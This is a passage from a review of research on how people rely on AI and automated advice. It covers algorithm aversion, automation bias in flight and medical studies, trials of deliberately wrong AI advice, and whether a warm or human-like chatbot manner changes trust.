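If a task's subjectivity puts people off using a machine only because they expect the machine to do such tasks badly, subjectivity should not matter when they expect it to do well. In Qin and colleagues' data, the logic ratings did not predict appreciation, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Medicine and the fear of neglect

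The clearest test of people's wish for personal treatment comes from medicine. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) revisit ten experiments they published in 2019. People were less likely to use health care from an AI than from a comparable human, and would pay more to switch from the AI to the human than the other way around.

Longoni and colleagues attribute resistance to medical AI to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will overlook a patient's particular characteristics and circumstances. They tested this by removing the grounds for the worry. Resistance disappeared when the AI tailored its care to the patient, and when people were considering care for someone else. It also disappeared when a human doctor kept the final decision, but this is weaker evidence because people may value a doctor's oversight for other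 reasons, such as having someone to hold responsible.

Qin and colleagues' coders rated whether a task needs personal treatment, but in Longoni and colleagues' experiment with tailored care, participants accepted an AI for such a task once they thought it could provide that treatment. Aversion to AI for tasks like checking moles may therefore depend on how impersonal the AI seems, which its designers can change.

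*Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) disputed the strength of this resistance after reanalysing three of the experiments. Participants had compared two providers on a seven-point scale, with 4 meaning indifference. When the AI had a better record than the human, average ratings ranged from 4.64 to 5.97, so people preferred the AI. Longoni and colleagues had called resistance robust even when the AI performed better, because people favoured a better AI less strongly than they favoured a better human.

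Longoni and colleagues reply that they never claimed people always reject medical AI, and that a preference for humans is one consideration among several. The two sides largely agree on the data, in which people choose the human when the records are equal and the AI when its record is clearly better. Pezzo and Beckstead still worry that later authors will cite such research as if greater accuracy could not overcome people's aversion to AI.

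In another of the experiments, people chose among providers that differed in type (human or AI), accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and cost ($20, $40 or $60). Provider type affected their choices most, with accuracy close behind and cost far behind. That ranking depends on the options, though, because accuracy varied by only six percentage points and would probably have come first if some providers had been right half the time. Medicine also doesn't stand out across the wider literature, since Zehnle and colleagues' average for health care, −0.19, is close to their overall figure.

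### Harder questions

People might also turn to an algorithm when they find a question difficult. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran three experiments with 1,500 people, who estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw advice and then estimated again. A label attributed the advice to either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people, so the algorithm had no obvious advantage in data.

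In the first experiment, the advice was always correct. On easy photographs, people gave it about 11 percentage points more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and on hard ones the gap grew by another 3.6 points. In the second experiment, each person saw both labels, and the algorithm's advantage was clear only on the hard photographs. Earlier studies had found that difficulty made no difference or made people rely on algorithms less, so its effect is not settled. Bogert and colleagues argue that they varied difficulty more strongly and precisely than those studies did.

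Their third experiment is the most relevant to over-reliance, because half of the advice was double the true number. People gave wrong advice 11 points less weight than correct advice when it was labelled as coming from a crowd, and more than 14 points less when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. Bogert and colleagues conclude that people penalise algorithms more for bad advice. But the extra penalty was about 3.5 points, while the algorithm label added 5.9 points of weight to begin with. People therefore seem to have followed wrong advice at least as much when they thought it came from an algorithm, even though they were better at telling it apart from correct advice.

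The label may also have affected how carefully people worked. In the first experiment, those who received the algorithm's advice became more confident in their own first guesses over the series and spent slightly less time on each photograph. The two groups did not differ on the first photograph, before any advice appeared.

### Does the design of the studies produce the aversion?

Zehnle and colleagues argue in *Not all AI is created equal* that resistance to AI is "often an artifact of how researchers study it". Their strongest evidence is that aversion depends on which human the AI is compared with. In 81% of the effects that human was an expert, and the average effect was −0.27. When the human was not an expert, the average was 0.01, which means there was no aversion on average. Logg and colleagues point out that preferring the expert need not be a mistake. The preference is easier to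 defend if the experimenter has said nothing about the AI's record, and Zehnle and colleagues' data include no information on relative performance for 275 of the 440 effects.

Letting people compare the advisers side by side seems to increase aversion. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of −0.38 when the same people responded to both advisers, and −0.19 when each person responded to only one. Qin and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but Li and colleagues found no difference.

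The evidence that aversion fades under realistic conditions is weaker. Zehnle and colleagues report that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but the differences for each feature of realism are small and could be due to chance. The average effect was −0.14 in studies of actual behaviour and −0.23 in others, and −0.16 in studies with real incentives and −0.22 in those without. Field studies averaged −0.25, slightly more negative than the −0.21 for other studies. Li and colleagues did find clearly higher acceptance when participants could earn a reward for doing well.

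Schaap and colleagues tried to remove the imbalance by describing both advisers in equal detail. In the first of three experiments, 211 people in Britain imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and chose between an algorithm and a human expert. Each option had an estimated return of 3% or 21%, and either let the investor make the final decision or didn't. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average was 3.75, which is not reliably different from the midpoint of 4. The researchers conclude from all three experiments, with 841 people in total, that there is little sign of a default aversion to algorithms. But the first experiment can't rule out a small aversion, because they had planned its sample to detect larger effects and its estimate (d = −0.11) was close to Li and colleagues' average.

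Information about accuracy has a similar effect in other studies. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, people gave more weight to human than to AI advice when the advisers were equally reliable, but not when accuracy varied between advisers. *In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) found that people were about equally divided in simple choices between a human and an algorithm. When they learned something about the algorithm, many moved towards it, but many others did not.

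People's choice of adviser may also reveal little about how they use its advice. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) asked people to forecast geopolitical events in two studies. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, and in the second study they liked a mixture of the two best. None of these preferences affected how much people changed their forecasts after seeing the advice. That depended mainly on how close the advice was to their first estimate and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

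Some experiments may contradict each other because they measure people's responses to algorithms differently. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, note that seeing the outcomes of forecasts turned people away from algorithms in one group of studies and towards them in another. The first group asked people which forecast they preferred, while the second measured how they used advice. Harvey and De Baets suggest that this difference could explain the reversal, although the groups also used different forecasting tasks.

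A user who says she would rather ask a person may still rely too much on a chatbot, adopting its wrong answer because it is close to what she already thought. Surveys that find widespread distrust of AI are therefore poor evidence that people will catch its mistakes.

### From labels to personas

Nearly all of this research varies the source label, usually between a human and a machine. Someone choosing between a warm and a neutral version of the same assistant can't use an average preference for humans over machines to predict which version users will follow, because users know that both are AI.

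The findings could still apply to personas if an assistant's manner changes the beliefs that affect how people respond to labels. A warm manner might make an assistant seem more attentive to the individual, and a neutral one might make it seem more capable. If so, warmth would increase reliance most on tasks like therapy, and neutrality on tasks like fraud detection. The closest support comes from Castelo and colleagues, who found that people used algorithms more for subjective tasks when the algorithms seemed more capable of human emotion. However, an assistant can sound friendly without convincing anyone that it feels anything.

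The meta-analyses contain little evidence on an AI's manner, and it is inconsistent. Only 49 of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 effects involved human-like AI. People were more accepting of AI in these comparisons, with an average effect of −0.07 compared with −0.23 for the rest, but the difference could be due to chance. Li and colleagues had 18 such effects out of 287. They found that human-likeness lowered acceptance by 0.38 after adjusting for other features. Without the adjustment, the drop was only 0.15, which could also be due to chance. They counted an AI as human-like if it imitated human looks or used human-like language, so a robot with a face and a chatty text assistant would fall into the same category.

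## What is automation bias, and does it depend on how a system talks?

Automation bias means relying on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, and so missing the system's errors. Algorithm aversion and appreciation, by contrast, describe how people treat a machine compared with a person. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where the systems they studied had no persona and only displayed a warning or a short instruction. If people miss the errors of such systems, over-reliance doesn't require friendliness, although friendliness might still add to it.

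### Omission and commission

People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it, or even though other information contradicts it. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to summarise a lease. The tenant makes an omission error if the summary leaves out a penalty for moving out early and the tenant never learns of it. The tenant makes a commission error if the summary gives the notice period as one month when the lease requires two, and the tenant acts on it.

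Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in a simulated-flight experiment published in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

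| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Failed to announce it | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is what remains after subtracting the other rows from the total.)

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for people without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one person followed none. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gives the same three percentages. Skitka's report also puts accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but its averages imply 59%.

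The aid still improved performance overall because it was right so often. Based on the averages in the table, it increased correct responses by about 0.13 for each event it handled properly and reduced them by about 0.52 for each one it got wrong. If people had kept responding the same way, they would have done better without the aid only if it had failed on more than about one event in five.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots knew of five other indicators they could check, yet nearly all of them shut the engine down. Afterwards they said that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots who described their decisions were likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. Users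 who are asked whether they check an assistant's answers may therefore reply sincerely but inaccurately.

### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey explain both kinds of error through attention in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Checking a system that is nearly always right rarely turns up a problem, so an operator with several tasks shifts attention to the ones that need it more. As long as nothing goes wrong, the operator checks even less, and so isn't watching when the system fails.

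Earlier experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) support this account. People flew a simulator while an automated system monitored the engine. They caught fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, but only when they had other tasks to do at the same time.

A user with no other tasks may have similar reasons to stop checking. If each answer takes two minutes to check and one in ten is wrong, she will spend about 20 minutes for each error she finds. If one in a hundred is wrong, she will spend more than three hours. More accurate assistants therefore make checking less rewarding, even though each remaining error may be just as harmful. People also defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to confirm independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education.

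Inattention may not explain every commission error. Skitka distinguishes people who never look at the other evidence from people who see it and discount it in favour of the computer. The second group would be judging which source to believe, and the way a system talks seems more likely to influence that judgement than where people look. Skitka told Aviation Today that people often regard computers as authority figures and assume they are smarter than their users. She also suggested that people work less hard when they share a task, even with a machine.

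The flight experiment offers some support for the idea of shared responsibility. Participants who felt more strongly that the aid had let them off-load responsibility also followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 is perfect). There is less support for the idea that people thought the machine infallible, since on average they estimated that 82% of its instructions were correct, when 94% were.

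Those who thought the aid made more mistakes followed fewer wrong instructions (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's report interprets this the other way round, as if people who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the result contradictory. But participants were asked how often the aid was wrong, so a higher answer meant less faith in it. The correlation still doesn't show that doubt made people careful, because participants answered after the flights, and anyone who had checked the gauges would have noticed more of the aid's mistakes and avoided them.

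In a second experiment by Skitka, 144 participants flew alone or in pairs, and the system displayed the word "Verify" with every instruction for half of the crews. Neither the prompt nor a second crew member made a detectable difference to either kind of error. Training that explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six with the usual training to 2.59, but it had no detectable effect on omission errors.

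This experiment is the closest the early flight research comes to testing wording. It was small enough to miss a modest effect, and one added word is a much smaller change than a new persona. But the prompt appeared with right and wrong instructions alike, as a persona would, so it didn't help people decide which ones to check.

People's sense of responsibility may matter more than reminders. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. But the experiment's attempt to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect on their performance, so those who felt accountable may just have been more careful to begin with.

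### Do people think of machines as objective, or even perfect?

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher, proposed that features of an interface can trigger mental shortcuts. One is the "machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are accurate, objective and unbiased. His theory predicts that machine-like features will themselves increase trust. A neutral manner might strengthen the assumption by making an assistant seem more like a machine.

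Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, tested the idea with 160 people booking an airline ticket. Participants were more willing to give their credit-card details to a machine agent than to a human one. People who already believed strongly that machines are trustworthy disclosed more to the machine than those who believed it less, but the two groups did not differ in what they told the human. This fits the theory well, since the shortcut should affect only people who hold the belief, and only when a machine prompts it.

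However, the experiment measured willingness to share private data, and someone can trust a machine not to steal a card number while doubting its medical advice. The results on source labels are also mixed. Logg and colleagues found the algorithm appreciation that the machine heuristic predicts, but Qin and colleagues found aversion for many kinds of task, so if people do use the heuristic, they don't use it for everything.

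According to the other theory, people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so they trust it readily at first and then quickly lose that trust when they see it fail. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, found that people said they favoured automated aids over human ones but were more likely to ignore the automated aids when they should have used them. The researchers suggested this happens because people hold a "perfect automation" schema, so a machine's mistake violates their expectations in a way that a person's does not.

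In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Explaining why the aid might err restored some of their trust and made them rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. Explaining errors can therefore increase over-reliance, whether or not the system sounds warm.

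Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree, and Reliability*, found a more limited version of this fragility. Participants screened luggage with advice from a human or an automated aid, each described as either an expert or a novice. When the advisers were right only 70% of the time, people relied less on the "expert" machine than on the "expert" human, but they always accepted more advice from the "novice" machine than from the "novice" human. Errors seem to have reduced reliance mainly where the description had raised expectations.

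People might lose less trust in a machine that makes mistakes if it seems human. In *Almost Human*, De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and made the advice gradually less reliable. Trust fell less the more human-like the adviser was, especially when people were more uncertain. The differences between advisers largely disappeared when they also tried to repair trust as a person would after a mistake.

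In that experiment, people kept trusting a more human-like adviser for longer as its advice got worse, even though it deserved less trust. This could be useful after an isolated mistake by a good system, since people would be less likely to abandon advice that was still better than their own judgement. However, De Visser and colleagues varied how human-like the adviser was, which is different from how warm it was, because a human-like character can be cold. Their results suggest that a plain, machine-like assistant might lose users' trust sooner after a visible error, but they don't show how people respond to errors they never notice.

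### Trials of wrong AI advice

In more recent experiments, researchers have deliberately given people wrong advice from AI. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and Reliance on AI*, had people make decisions with money at stake. Simply knowing that advice came from an AI led participants to follow it even when it contradicted the information they had and their own assessment. Their choices often left other people worse off too. The researchers did not vary how the AI spoke, so this is an effect of the source label.

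Doctors have followed systems that use even fewer words. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each scan, the radiologists saw a suggested category on the standard scale for reporting mammograms, and they believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

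Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the system's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Expertise helped, but the very experienced group's accuracy still fell by 37 percentage points, even though the system gave only a category. According to the review, these numbers do not carry over directly to practice because the system was simulated.

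*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

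Physicians who received only error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed recommendations in half of the cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model.

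The trial shows that the errors affected physicians who were free to ignore them. It had no group without AI, so it can't show how much worse the errors made physicians than they would have been alone. Part of the gap between the groups may come from correct help that the second group did not receive. Everyone took the course, so the trial also can't show whether it made physicians less vulnerable. NEJM Clinician calls the danger a "fluency trap", but the researchers varied whether the recommendations were correct and did not compare fluent errors with clumsy ones.

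Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did include people without AI. They tested for "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost $11 together, and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs $1, but it costs 50 cents. In the first of three experiments, 238 people could consult GPT-4o on every puzzle and 121 had no AI. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer on some puzzles and argue confidently for the tempting wrong one on others.

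Participants consulted the model on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with access to the model were more confident in their answers overall than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong. The table shows the share of puzzles people solved correctly in this experiment and in the third experiment, which tested whether rewards and feedback made people more careful. The AI columns include puzzles on which people chose not to consult the model.

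| Experiment | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (359 people) | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no reward or feedback (212 people) | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with reward and feedback (238 people) | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates the harm the assistant did. People without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by choosing the same tempting answer. In the first experiment, access to a wrong assistant lowered accuracy by 14 points across all puzzles, but people consulted it on only 53% of them. If those who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points. So of every 100 people who consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer, about 80 followed it, and about 27 of the 100 would have been right without it.

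Because of this, even a very poor assistant left people slightly better off. Averaged over the AI's right and wrong answers, people with AI solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those without it. Based on the figures from the first experiment, people would have done better alone only if the model had been wrong more than about 64% of the time. That threshold would be far lower for questions people usually get right alone, as it was in the flight simulator.

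The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), but when Shaw and Nave pooled the experiments, they found that people under time pressure corrected wrong advice less often. They gave the right answer in 6.2% of the cases in which they consulted the model and it was wrong, about 12 percentage points less often than people who weren't under time pressure. A tone that prompted doubt would be of limited use to someone with no time to work out a better answer.

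In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% for people without rewards or feedback. They also followed right answers slightly more often (92.2% vs. 87.6%). The rewards and feedback therefore made them better at telling good advice from bad, rather than warier of advice in general.

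Even with rewards and feedback, wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by 19 points, from 64.2% when they worked alone to 45.5%, compared with a drop of 12 points for people without rewards and feedback. The baseline comes from only one puzzle per person, so the increase in harm may not be real, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback reduced it.

These results also bear on the idea that trust in machines is fragile. People who received feedback had many chances to see the assistant fail, yet they did not start to reject its right answers. The comparison covers only puzzles on which they consulted the assistant, so it would miss anyone who lost trust and stopped asking. Participants received a reward for accuracy as well as feedback, and either could have made them work harder.

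Shaw and Nave used seven puzzles designed to have tempting wrong answers, and found that people will adopt a chatbot's bad reasoning when they could have rejected it. These puzzles are too narrow a test to establish the general view that Wharton Executive Education (2026) attributes to Shaw and Nave, that AI is as influential in today's decision making as intuition and deliberation. Shaw and Nave suggest that the AI's fluency and perceived authority probably affect how often people adopt its bad reasoning, but they varied neither.

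### What a change of tone could affect

The early aviation aids and the mammogram system were about as neutral as a system can be, and people still made serious errors by following them. Making a chatbot less friendly would bring it closer to these systems, so there is good reason to doubt that a neutral manner would prevent automation bias. But these experiments don't show that warm and neutral assistants are equally risky, because none of them included a warm version for comparison. Similarly, *Augmentation or erosion?* describes fluent, assured language as a plausible cause of automation bias that the studies it reviewed had not tested directly.

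Tone could most plausibly affect automation bias by changing what people believe about the adviser. If users defer to a computer because it seems authoritative, a chatty manner might weaken that impression, while a neutral one might strengthen it by making the assistant seem more impartial. Researchers have measured this perceived objectivity in experiments on sycophantic chatbots. If users check less because they feel the assistant shares responsibility for the task, a caring manner might encourage that feeling. These two effects would work against each other, and the evidence on automation doesn't show which is larger.

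Tone might also affect what happens after a user notices a mistake. People could forgive a human-like assistant more easily and keep using it, judging by de Visser and colleagues' evidence. That would be harmful if its answers were getting worse, but helpful if the mistake was rare. An assistant might recover trust by explaining its errors, as the aid in the camouflage experiments did, whether or not it sounds human.

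In this research, changing the content of a model's advice has so far had clearer effects than changing its tone. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares formats for a model's explanations to radiologists. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning improved their diagnoses most, while a differential diagnosis, which lists several possible conditions, made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Step-by-step reasoning gives radiologists claims they can check against the image, and changing its tone adds nothing more to check.

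Tone also does little to make checking easier. A neutral reply takes as long to verify as a warm one, and the user's other work is just as urgent. A tone that made people more suspicious could persuade some of them to check anyway, but if it were the same for every answer, it wouldn't help them choose which ones to check.

Omission errors are the hardest to prevent by changing how an assistant talks. A user who distrusts a claim can look it up, but when a fact is missing, she has no claim to prompt her to check. If an assistant's summary of a lease leaves out the penalty clause, the tenant would have to read the lease to find it, however the assistant had worded the rest.

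## Does a warm or human-like manner make people follow advice more?

Several experiments with chatbots have directly varied an adviser's manner. A warm or human-like manner consistently made the system seem more like a person, but the experiments provide little evidence that it makes people trust the system much more. There is less evidence on whether people accept more wrong answers from a warm chatbot than from a neutral one. In a fact-checking experiment with 199 people, they did, but they may have accepted more of the warm chatbot's right answers too.

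A manner can be human-like without being warm, but some of these experiments changed both at once, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of warmth.

### Seeming human

People seem to anthropomorphize an assistant, or attribute human characteristics to it, more because of its wording than its name or picture. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) varied all three. The fully machine-like version had a picture of a computer, the name "bot#15789" and distant, procedural language. People rated a version with a human photo, a human name and human-like wording as more human than that one (d = 0.35, or about a third of the typical spread in people's ratings). They also rated it as more human than a version with the same photo and name but machine-like wording, by a similar margin (d = 0.41), so the photo and name apparently had no effect without the human-like wording.

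Warmth is part of what makes wording seem human. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, 58 people each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. The researchers set its warmth and its competence separately to a minimal, medium or maximal level. Raising warmth from minimal to maximal made the chatbot seem 1.3 points more human on a seven-point scale, and 1.0 of those points came from the step to medium. Raising competence had no detectable effect on how human it seemed.

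The largest study of the question is *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025). In two experiments, 3,500 people from ten countries talked with GPT-4o in their own languages about everyday subjects such as food. In the first, 1,100 people used the same chatbot, and almost 68% found it somewhat or completely human-like. When asked what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% its grasp of their point of view and 23% its speed, while fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth.

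That doesn't mean warmth had no effect on them. Everyone in the first experiment met the same chatbot, so nobody could notice a change in its warmth, and people are often poor judges of what influences them. The second experiment, with 2,400 people in six of the countries, is better evidence because the researchers varied the chatbot's manner in two ways:

- **Design.** The human-like version had a human name and a human emoji, used slang and emojis, and replied at varying speeds. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a uniform, neutral style.
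- **Sociability.** The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other kept to a factual, task-oriented tone.

Sociability alone raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.18 on a five-point scale, design alone by 0.20, and the two together by 0.39. None of this changed how competent or intelligent the chatbot seemed.

People's impressions also depend on what they have heard about AI before they use it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) divided 470 participants into four groups. Three groups each watched a different video, under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines that predict the next word, as tools for everyday tasks, or as companions that might connect with their users. The fourth group watched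 nothing. All participants then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions. The companion group's ratings averaged 2.8 out of 7, compared with 2.4 for everyone else. A second experiment with different people nine months later found the same effect. Advertising a plain-mannered assistant as a friend may therefore undo some of what the plain manner achieves.

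### Trust

After the conversation, participants in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' second experiment played a trust game like Samson and Zaleskiewicz's, with 100 points worth real money. The AI received triple the amount they sent and chose how much to return. Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (d = 0.002).

A small experiment can find a difference close to zero even when there is a real effect. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out differences larger than a chosen size, here d = 0.20, which is conventionally a small effect. The data ruled out a larger difference between any two versions, including the two that differed only in sociability, but a smaller effect remains possible.

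This game is an indirect test of whether people would follow the chatbot's advice. The researchers told participants that the AI wanted to maximise its own points, so participants may have doubted its generosity but still believed its facts. But people's ratings of trust, which included a question on whether the chatbot's information was correct, did not rise overall either. In Samson and Zaleskiewicz's version, people sent much more to an AI described as a partner than to one described as an opponent. This shows that beliefs about an AI's intentions can affect how people play. The most likely reason for the null result is therefore that a friendly chat about food didn't change those beliefs.

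The averages could hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design increased people's stated trust, their wish to use the chatbot again and their sense of it as a friend. In Japan, all three fell with the version that had the human-like design but not the sociability. Because that version wasn't warm, the result is weak evidence that warmth backfires in Japan. The researchers present the country results as exploratory, with only about 100 people per version in each country. They estimated 108 such effects (three versions, six outcomes and six countries), and about five would pass the usual significance test by chance even if none were real.

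*Anthropomorphism and Trust* found that a chatbot's warmth increased people's trust in it, but much less than its competence did. Raising competence from minimal to maximal added 2.3 points on a seven-point trust scale, while raising warmth from minimal to maximal added 0.6. Nearly all of the gain from warmth came between minimal and medium, and raising it further made no detectable difference. If this holds for real products, toning down a gushing assistant to ordinary friendliness would barely change trust, and removing the friendliness altogether would lower it slightly.

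The same paper tested two kinds of empathy separately in another 57 people. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed that it understood the user's state of mind, but not when it seemed to share the user's feelings. Understanding someone's situation is arguably part of giving good advice, so people may have trusted the chatbot more because it seemed more competent.

Warmth may have raised trust in one study and not the other because the studies were designed differently. In the smaller study, each participant encountered all nine combinations of warmth and competence in turn, which makes differences easy to notice. In the larger study, by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, each participant encountered only one version. Most users also know only their assistant's default manner, so the larger study is a better guide to how they would behave.

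Older results also link perceived competence to reliance. When Zhou and colleagues tested greetings in a 2024 trivia game, players who came to see the greeting agent as warmer, more competent or more human also relied on it more. When the three impressions were considered together, competence explained most of the differences in reliance. Across the individual greetings, warmth and reliance were only loosely related. "I'm happy to help!" made the agent seem 49% warmer and raised reliance by 2.9%. "I'm here to help" made it seem 26% warmer but had almost no effect on reliance, while a stiff offer of assistance that made it seem less human raised reliance by 1.7%. Only 50 people took part, and their points were not worth money, so the ranking of the greetings may not replicate.

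*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested two other cues with 2,165 US adults, who asked a simulated language model preset questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same answers, but some people only read them while others also heard a synthetic voice speak them. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". The voice made the system seem more human and its answers seem more accurate. It did not change how trustworthy people found the system overall, or whether they said they would check the answers elsewhere.

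Saying "I" had no general effect, but it made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, and answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. The researchers speculate that "I" might make the system sound like an expert on medication, and suggest that it might make career advice sound like opinion. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for the two cues in 1,530 adults. The voice raised perceived accuracy in every generation, although the youngest adults trusted the system least.

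In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, people who saw the system as more human trusted it much more, but neither of the cues the researchers controlled changed how trustworthy people found it overall. Some people may be inclined both to see machines as human and to trust them. A survey would find the same strong link, but a designer who removed human-like features because of it might not change how much people trust the system.

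Chen and colleagues found that a video presenting language models as companions made them seem most human, but people trusted the models' output more after a video presenting them as tools. Trust averaged 4.8 out of 7 after the tool video and 4.3 after the companion video. People may reasonably expect more accuracy from a tool than from a companion.

### Engagement

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people did send more messages to the most human-like chatbot than to the least human-like one (d = 0.25). If message counts follow a bell curve, the typical user of the most human-like chatbot sent more messages than about 60% of people using the least human-like one.

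Part of this increase may have come simply from the sociable chatbot's follow-up questions, since people tend to answer questions. The researchers add that users and the chatbot both wrote more, each probably leading the other to do so. But companies have reason to value longer conversations whatever the cause, and users seem to want the human-like manner that produces them. In the first experiment, 76% said they would prefer an AI that was more human-like than the one they had just used.

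Someone who sends ten messages may be questioning the answer or enjoying a pleasant chat, so a longer conversation is not in itself a sign of over-reliance. Engagement would be more worrying if it replaced checking, and the fact-checking experiment offers some evidence on whether it does.

### Agreeing with wrong answers

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 604 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions along with answers from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and this measure of reliance hardly varied between groups, from 74.4% after the tool video to 76.6% after the companion video.

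The one exception was when Theta contradicted itself. People then agreed with it 62% of the time on average, but those who had watched the machine video did so only 57% of the time. They agreed with its consistent answers as readily as anyone else, so the video seems to have made them more alert to contradictions rather than warier in general. Being alert to contradictions couldn't improve accuracy much in this experiment, because the researchers had made contradictory answers right as often as consistent ones. It would help with a real model if its contradictory answers were wrong more often.

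Theta's wording was the same for everyone, so the experiment shows the effect of descriptions but not of manner. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested manner and let people check the answers. Its 199 participants each got six multiple-choice questions, along with answers from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. Every participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones.

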